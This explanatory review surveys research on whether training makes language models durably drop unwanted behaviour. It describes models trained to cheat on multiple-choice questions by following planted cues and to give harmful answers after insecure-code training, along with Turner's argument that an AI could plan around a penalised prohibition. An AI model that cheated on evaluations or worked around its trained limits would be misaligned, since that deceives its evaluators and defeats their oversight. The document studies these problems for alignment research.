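### Failure within a single task

A replacement behavior can keep failing even when a model's weights are fixed. For example, a coding agent may call a library function several times and get the same error each time. Whether it then tries something else depends on how it was trained to respond to failure.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied this with small language models playing text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a locked chest but fails at random one time in five. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and only another tool, such as a hammer, opens the chest. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing".

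The researchers trained the models from scratch on nine million games by a scripted player that tries the key first and becomes more willing to switch after each failure. If locks change with probability v, the correct belief that a lock has changed after k failures is

π(k) = v/(v + (1 − v)0.2^k)

With one chance left, the key works with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is more likely to work when π is above 0.44. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer over the key for a rule that changes 5 percent of the time.

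| Failures of the key | Correct belief that the lock has changed | Choice of hammer before reinforcement learning | Choice of hammer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as the scripted player did. Afterward, they more consistently kept using the key when it was the better choice and switched when it wasn't. For rules that changed 30 percent of the time, one failure was enough to justify switching, and the share choosing the hammer at that point rose from 67 to 84 percent.

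This held only if the models already switched often enough for training to reward it. When the original games included a timely switch in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, the models learned to switch in nine of ten training runs with small groups of attempts. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs. Training then cut their already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

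Near that boundary, most runs learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the outcome by estimating, before training, how many groups of attempts would include at least one successful switch. Runs with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. A strong KL penalty raised the number of groups needed by about half.

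The resemblance to the third phase is limited. As in an animal experiment, a response that used to work stops working and the agent tries another. But the key is the model's oldest habit, and the model had not previously used the hammer on that chest and then given it up. The experiment has no second phase, so switching to the hammer is closer to searching for a new solution than to returning to an old one. The scripted player did go back to the key when the hammer failed, which is a little more like resurgence, but the researchers measured only switches away from the key.

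A closer test would first train a model to open chests with a key. It would then make the key useless and reward using a hammer until the model rarely tried the key. Next, with the weights fixed, the hammer would fail several times in one game. If the model then tried the key more often than an equally familiar tool that had never opened a chest, the likely reason would be that using the key had once been rewarded. Training some models on games in which both the key and the hammer fail would be a counterpart to on/off training.

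Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tested OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, on single decisions from their puzzles. After one failure, the final version switched tools 95 percent of the time when the usual tool was only weakly associated with the obstacle, and 74 percent when the association was strong. Some of this gap existed before any failure, because the model was already less likely to abandon a strongly associated tool. The final version won only 60 percent of ordinary games, and nearly all its losses came from invalid replies, so the researchers could not use whole games to study how reinforcement learning changed its switching.

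## Arguments and experiments on replacement training in language models

Developers who want a language model to stop doing something can reward a different behavior, penalize the unwanted one or do both. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that a goal trained by reward will be more robust than a prohibition trained by penalty. A competing view is that fine-tuning changes a model so superficially that neither kind of training lasts. Researchers have tested this view much more than Turner's.

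### Turner's argument for positive goals

Turner's argument comes from shard theory, a research program that tries to predict which values a learner will acquire from its rewards. The overview *Shard Theory* defines a shard as a part of a neural network that becomes active in certain situations and steers behavior. A reward strengthens the computations that were active just before it. A baby who happens to get a red lollipop onto his tongue becomes more likely to reach for red disks. If crying then brings a lollipop within reach, the next reward strengthens the crying too, and the two behaviors form a chain. Large shards can eventually make plans, and the theory predicts that they will get around simpler shards that conflict with them. The overview says that the theory can't yet explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and that the program will probably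 fail.

Turner's example is a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Later, she turns to look at some juice nearby and drinks it, so she learns to turn. Later still, she wanders until she comes across juice, and learns to go and find it. Each new skill leads her to situations where the earlier ones earn rewards again, so her wish for juice grows from a reflex into a goal she can plan for.

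Turner argues that a trained rule against killing would not grow in this way. Suppose developers penalize an AI system whenever it kills someone in training, and it learns to hold back. Avoiding the penalty may strengthen the rule a little, because the outcome was better than expected, but it doesn't lead the system to new situations in which the rule is rewarded. The rule stays primitive while the system's other goals become more sophisticated, and the rule interferes with them. An obvious plan to remove the rule might trigger it, because the system would foresee more killing. A subtler plan could keep the killing from being noticeable, so the rule would never activate. Turner therefore recommends training a wish to protect and help people, which could reinforce itself as the wish for juice does.

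Turner's argument is about competition among a system's own goals, a different danger from resurgence. Turner describes a wish to help that reinforces itself, but this process stops if training continues without rewarding help. Turner presents the argument as a guess based on intuition.

### Objections about variation and the zero point

One reader objected that learning depends on how much the system's choices change its reward. A child near a glass of juice gets a reward only if she walks up to it, so she has something to learn. A system that stays well away from killing gets the same result whatever else it does. But positive goals can have the same problem. A child who always carries a juice dispenser gets juice whatever she does, and a child in a desert never gets any. GRPO likewise gives a model nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a problem earn the same reward. By this reasoning,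 a wish to help would stop growing once helping always succeeded.

Others suggested that avoiding something can also take planning. To avoid moldy food, for example, a person has to throw out old food, buy fresh ingredients and cook them. If it were very easy to kill people by accident, a rule against killing might also have to become sophisticated. Turner expected some development in that case, but thought it would come from a fact about the world, not from anything the rule had done. Turner still felt there was an important difference, but couldn't say exactly what it was.

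Another reader doubted that reward and penalty differ in principle, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the differences between actions unchanged. An ideal learner should behave the same whether helping earns 1 and not helping earns 0, or helping earns 0 and not helping earns −1. Turner replied that this is true only of optimal policies, which choose the best action in every situation. In real training, rewarding an approach to juice strengthens the computations behind it and makes them more general, while a penalty weakens them. Two systems could therefore learn different habits even if the best behavior were the same for both. The reader accepted the point but still thought it useful to check what an optimal policy would do.

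The strength of Turner's reply depends on the training method. A simple policy-gradient learner with a baseline of zero updates only after successes if the rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, and only after failures if they are 0 and −1. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the update.

However, penalizing an old behavior is not just a shifted version of rewarding its replacement, because a model can usually do something else entirely.

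| Training signal | Old behavior | Replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the replacement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with 1 subtracted from everything | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Penalize the old behavior | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in the value of doing neither. The penalty does not favor the replacement over doing neither, which for an assistant might mean refusing to answer. This difference is a clearer reason than the sign of the reward to expect the two methods to produce different results.

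### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

The choice between reward and penalty may matter less if fine-tuning leaves most of what a model has learned intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested whether it does in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), with small networks of the type used in language models. The networks first learned several tasks, including counting how often a given letter appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

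Some networks seemed to learn this shortcut. They became much worse at reporting the number of a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons made them better at that task and worse at counting b's. The researchers call the small addition that fine-tuning makes a wrapper, because the old ability is still underneath. The evidence was strongest when they fine-tuned with small adjustments to the weights, as developers often do.

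Jain and colleagues also used models that wrote short children's stories and could include a plot twist on request. They fine-tuned these models in several ways to leave out twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model was pretrained on stories without twists and then learned to write them.

Two of the fine-tuned models are the fairest to compare with the control, because all three started retraining with twists in 12 percent of their stories. After 30 training steps, the two fine-tuned models wrote twists in 56 and 44 percent of stories, compared with 31 percent for the control. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44 and 31 percent is two stories. Prediction error gives clearer evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level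 that the control never reached.

A psychologist would call this reacquisition, because the researchers trained the old behavior again. With the control, the result is good evidence that the ability had survived fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the behavior would return without retraining.

### The compression argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why fine-tuning might be so easy to undo. The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next word a probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to store it. A word with a probability of 50 percent takes one bit, and a word with 1 percent takes between six and seven. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text.

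Suppose a model learns from a huge pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set that teaches it to behave well, and a still smaller set of new data. The theory describes what happens as the new set grows:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k dγ₁/dl)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ₁ | Compression rate for the pretraining set (lower is better) |
| γ₂ | Compression rate for the alignment set (lower is better) |
| k | Size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set |
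| l | Size of the new set divided by the size of the alignment set |
| Θ | Proportional, up to constant factors |

As l increases, γ₁ falls and γ₂ rises, which means the model fits the pretraining set better and the alignment set worse. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set worsens 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining set improves, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer spring stretches less. Pretraining corresponds to the stiffer spring because it uses more data.

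The theorem applies to a model trained on all three sets together, but developers often fine-tune on only the new data. It also assumes that probabilities in all the sets follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. The equation accounts for the size of the alignment set but not for whether training on it rewarded good behavior or penalized bad behavior, so it gives no reason to expect either method to last longer.

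### Testing whether models spring back

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model at successive points during fine-tuning and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. For each pair of copies, they trained the earlier one on the later one's answers and the later one on the earlier one's answers. The later copy had the lower training loss, or prediction error, in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three data sets and three pairs of copies.

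The size of the difference varied widely. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the last copy back to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. For the same model, the losses in one comparison using a data set about truthfulness were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers as targets, so an earlier copy's answers might simply have been easier to predict.

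A second experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Performance fell quickly in the second round of training, then more slowly. Models trained on more positive or safe examples performed better before the second round but worse after it. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

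If more good examples make a model easier to corrupt, the result would differ from those in animals, where longer treatment reduced resurgence slightly or not at all. But the models in this experiment were trained directly on the unwanted behavior, so its return was at best reacquisition. An ordinary learning curve can also be steep at first and then flatten, so the shape alone doesn't prove that the models were returning to their pretrained state. Ordinary learning doesn't as easily explain why final performance was worse after more good examples.

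### Teaching a model to cheat and then to stop

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, came closer to a test of resurgence. They trained an unwanted behavior into two models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. They then suppressed the behavior and trained the models on something unrelated.

The unwanted behavior was cheating on multiple-choice questions. Of the 2,000 training questions, 80 percent began with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a line of grading code or a claim that a professor favored option E. In the training examples, the model referred to the cue partway through its reasoning and then gave the wrong answer it pointed to.

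The researchers measured cheating on test questions that a model answered correctly without a cue. They then added a cue and counted how often the model switched to the planted answer. GPT-OSS-20B cheated on 26.1 percent of these questions before it was trained to cheat and 70.3 percent afterward. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 19.8 and 71.9 percent.

The researchers then compared several treatments for suppressing the cheating, using another 1,000 questions with cues. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models trained on examples of sound reasoning that ended in the right answer. In GRPO, they made four attempts at each question and received a reward of 1 for the right answer, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual direction of training, made the models less likely to produce examples of cheating. The researchers combined it with ordinary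 training on questions without cues to preserve normal answers.

They also introduced PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). Once a model has almost stopped cheating, GRPO gives it little practice at recovering after it starts to cheat. PEARL saves answers in which the untreated model cheated, cuts them off at random points and has the model in training continue from there. The model earns a reward if it still reaches the right answer and a penalty if it reaches the planted one. It also practices answering questions from the beginning, as in GRPO.

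PEARL addresses a problem similar to the one in the response prevention hypothesis, where a rat that avoids the old lever never learns that pressing it is useless. The solution, as in on/off training, is to practice in conditions where the old behavior is likely to return.

Gradient ascent worked badly. GPT-OSS-20B still cheated on 44.7 percent of the test questions. Qwen3-4B cheated on only 0.6 percent, but the treatment had made its answers incoherent, so it answered less than 1 percent of questions with cues correctly. GRPO on its own also failed with Qwen3-4B, which continued to cheat and became much less accurate. SFT and PEARL worked on both models.

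### Cheating after unrelated training

The researchers next trained the treated models on 6,000 worked solutions, half in mathematics and half in coding. This training did not reward cheating or include the multiple-choice questions with cues. The table shows the cheating rate for each treatment, averaged over three runs.

| Treatment | GPT-OSS-20B: before unrelated training | After it | Qwen3-4B: before unrelated training | After it |
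|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

Cheating by GPT-OSS-20B roughly doubled after all three treatments. PEARL had the smallest rise in percentage points, at 2.1 compared with 5.2 for SFT and 5.8 for GRPO, but slightly the largest rise relative to its starting rate. As in the clinical studies of children, the ranking depends on whether researchers compare raw rates or proportions. PEARL clearly left the least cheating, mainly because it suppressed cheating better at the start.

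The changes also involve few questions. The test had 200 questions, and only those a model answered correctly without a cue counted toward its cheating rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rise after SFT was therefore from about 7 questions to about 12, and the rise after PEARL was from about 2 to about 5.

On Qwen3-4B, cheating rose by 0.6 percentage points after SFT, less than the variation between runs. PEARL still ended with the lowest rate, but its rate had risen by 2.4 points, slightly more than on GPT-OSS-20B.

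The large fall after GRPO on Qwen3-4B probably happened because the unrelated training repaired damage from the treatment. The model's accuracy on questions without cues had dropped to 25.1 percent, and training on the worked solutions raised it to 50.8 percent. Unrelated training can therefore reduce an unwanted behavior as well as bring some of it back.

### What the models were returning to

The cheating lessons may not have caused the later increase. GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading cues on 26.1 percent of questions before those lessons. The unrelated training after treatment may have partly restored that earlier tendency, as Ji and colleagues would predict, instead of reviving the cheating the model learned in the experiment.

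A control model could help separate these explanations. It would skip the cheating lessons but receive the same treatment and unrelated training as the other models. If its cheating rose just as much, the lessons would not be responsible. A few animal experiments use this kind of control by skipping Phase 1.

A second behavior in the same study fits the idea of a return to the original model. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which 29.5 percent of its sampled responses on unrelated topics were harmful, such as suggesting expired medicines to a user who says they are bored. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. No specific cue triggered it, so the treatments used 500 general examples of safe and helpful answers.

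Harmful answers did not return after the unrelated training. Their rate fell from 3.62 to 0.88 percent after SFT and stayed below 1 percent after GRPO and PEARL. Moving back toward the original model's behavior would have increased cheating in response to misleading cues, but it would not have brought back many harmful answers, because the original model gave them only 1.45 percent of the time.

Qwen3-4B fits this explanation less well. A simple pull toward the original model can't explain why it cheated far less after GRPO and the unrelated training (5.2 percent of questions) than it did originally (19.8 percent).

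### Retraining on the unwanted behavior

He and colleagues also tested reacquisition by training the treated models on the cheating examples again, which increased cheating much more than the unrelated training did. After 2,000 examples, GPT-OSS-20B cheated on 35.5 percent of questions following SFT, 36.3 percent following GRPO and 21.8 percent following PEARL. After the same amount of retraining, Qwen3-4B cheated less if it had been treated with SFT than with PEARL, so PEARL was not always the more durable method.

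In the results with insecure code, the original model, which had never learned the unwanted behavior, gave harmful answers 26.5 percent of the time after 18,000 training examples, counting repeats. After the same training, the rate was 14.8 percent for the model treated with SFT, 6.3 percent for a model given a short round of SFT followed by GRPO, and 1.7 percent for one given the same short round followed by PEARL. The treated models relearned the behavior more slowly than the original model learned it, whereas animals often relearn an old behavior faster than they first learned it.

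PEARL uses up to three times as many practice attempts as ordinary GRPO, which could explain part of its advantage. When the researchers gave GRPO the same number of attempts in the insecure-code experiment, 1.50 percent of its answers were harmful after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12 percent of PEARL's. They report this comparison only for insecure code, so the extra practice could have contributed more to PEARL's results on cheating.

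### Why the treatments don't separate replacement from penalty

None of these treatments shows whether a replacement lasts longer than a penalty. SFT is the closest to pure replacement training because the model sees only good answers. Making those answers more likely makes others less likely, but without specifically targeting the planted answer. GRPO and PEARL reward the right answer and penalize the planted one at the same time.

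Gradient ascent comes closest to a pure penalty, but the researchers combined it with training on normal answers. It also suppressed cheating poorly in one model and damaged the other. Their results for cheating after unrelated training do not include gradient ascent, so it cannot be compared with SFT, even roughly.

Removing the explicit penalties from GRPO would not completely solve the problem. Suppose one of four attempts gives the right answer, one gives the planted answer, and two give other wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The table shows how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt.

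| Answer | With the penalties used | With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for others |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.54 | +1.73 |
| Planted | −1.26 | −0.58 |
| Each other wrong answer | −0.14 | −0.58 |

Training discourages the planted answer in both versions because that answer always earns less than the group's average. The explicit penalty makes this effect about twice as strong and weakens the effect on other wrong answers. Comparing the two versions would therefore show what a targeted penalty adds, but the second version would still discourage cheating even without the penalty.

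A better experiment would train one group of models only on good examples and another only with a penalty for cheating. Both groups would need to cheat equally often and answer equally well before the unrelated training began. Otherwise, a difference in how much cheating was initially suppressed could be mistaken for a difference in how long the suppression lasts.

The unrelated training is also an imperfect substitute for the third phase of a resurgence experiment. Models were no longer trained on questions with cues, but they were still trained to solve problems by reasoning through them. That skill is close to the replacement behavior, so the training may still have supported the replacement to some extent.

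### A proposed test of persistence

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) propose an experiment on how long good conduct lasts when later training rewards only success at a task. They base it on a simple mathematical learner that chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The learner first learns in a human environment that rewards following the rule, then enters a sandbox, a training environment that rewards completing the task even if that breaks the rule.

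The learner keeps a count of which action each situation has rewarded. Its probability of breaking the rule is

f = (α + n)/(α + β + n_H + n)

Here n_H and n are the number of times it has encountered the situation in the human environment and in the sandbox, respectively. α and β describe its initial leaning toward each action, and setting both to 1 gives it no initial preference.

With 100 human experiences, the learner enters the sandbox with about a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule. The chance reaches 11 percent after 12 sandbox experiences and 50 percent after 100. Reversing the learner's usual choice takes about as many sandbox experiences as it had human experiences, but the first violation is likely to come much sooner. If an evaluator checks one decision after each sandbox experience, a violation becomes more likely than not within 12 checks for a learner with 100 human experiences,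 and within 37 for one with 1,000. The number of checks grows only with the square root of the number of human experiences.

A learner's memory of earlier training greatly affects how quickly sandbox experience changes its behavior. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result reverses its usual choice within seven sandbox experiences, however long its earlier training lasted. Brennan and colleagues found a similar effect of memory in small neural networks trained to predict which action would earn a reward. A network that kept training on its full history broke the rule 12 percent of the time after 21 sandbox experiences in each situation, while networks trained only on their newest experience broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four.

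The proposed experiment would test whether language models follow the same pattern. An open-weight model would act as an agent on tasks in which its goal can conflict with a rule. Some models would learn from human judgments and then in the sandbox, and others would do so in the reverse order. The researchers would vary the length of each stage. They would also compare supervised learning with reinforcement learning, and training on current data alone with training that replays earlier data.

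Brennan and colleagues would measure how quickly the sandbox increased violations and how much human feedback it took to undo behavior learned there. They would also check whether a model broke the rule more often when completing its task became more valuable. Finally, they would compare training with and without a KL penalty that holds the model close to a version that had already learned from human judgments. They expect a stronger penalty to slow the change.

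The proposal also examines whether training can produce something like an absolute prohibition. In the mathematical model, a prohibition built into the learner makes an action unavailable, so later experience can't weaken the prohibition or correct it if it is mistaken. Turner's criticism concerns a weaker kind, which a system learns from penalties and can get around in pursuit of its other goals.

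In the experiment as designed, a return to breaking the rule after human training would be reacquisition rather than resurgence, because the sandbox rewards breaking the rule. The mathematical model also assumes that one of the two actions always earns a reward, so it does not cover the case in which neither does. To test resurgence, researchers could first let language models learn to break the rule, then reward good conduct in some and penalize violations in others. The final stage would reward neither action and would include a control group that had never learned to break the rule.
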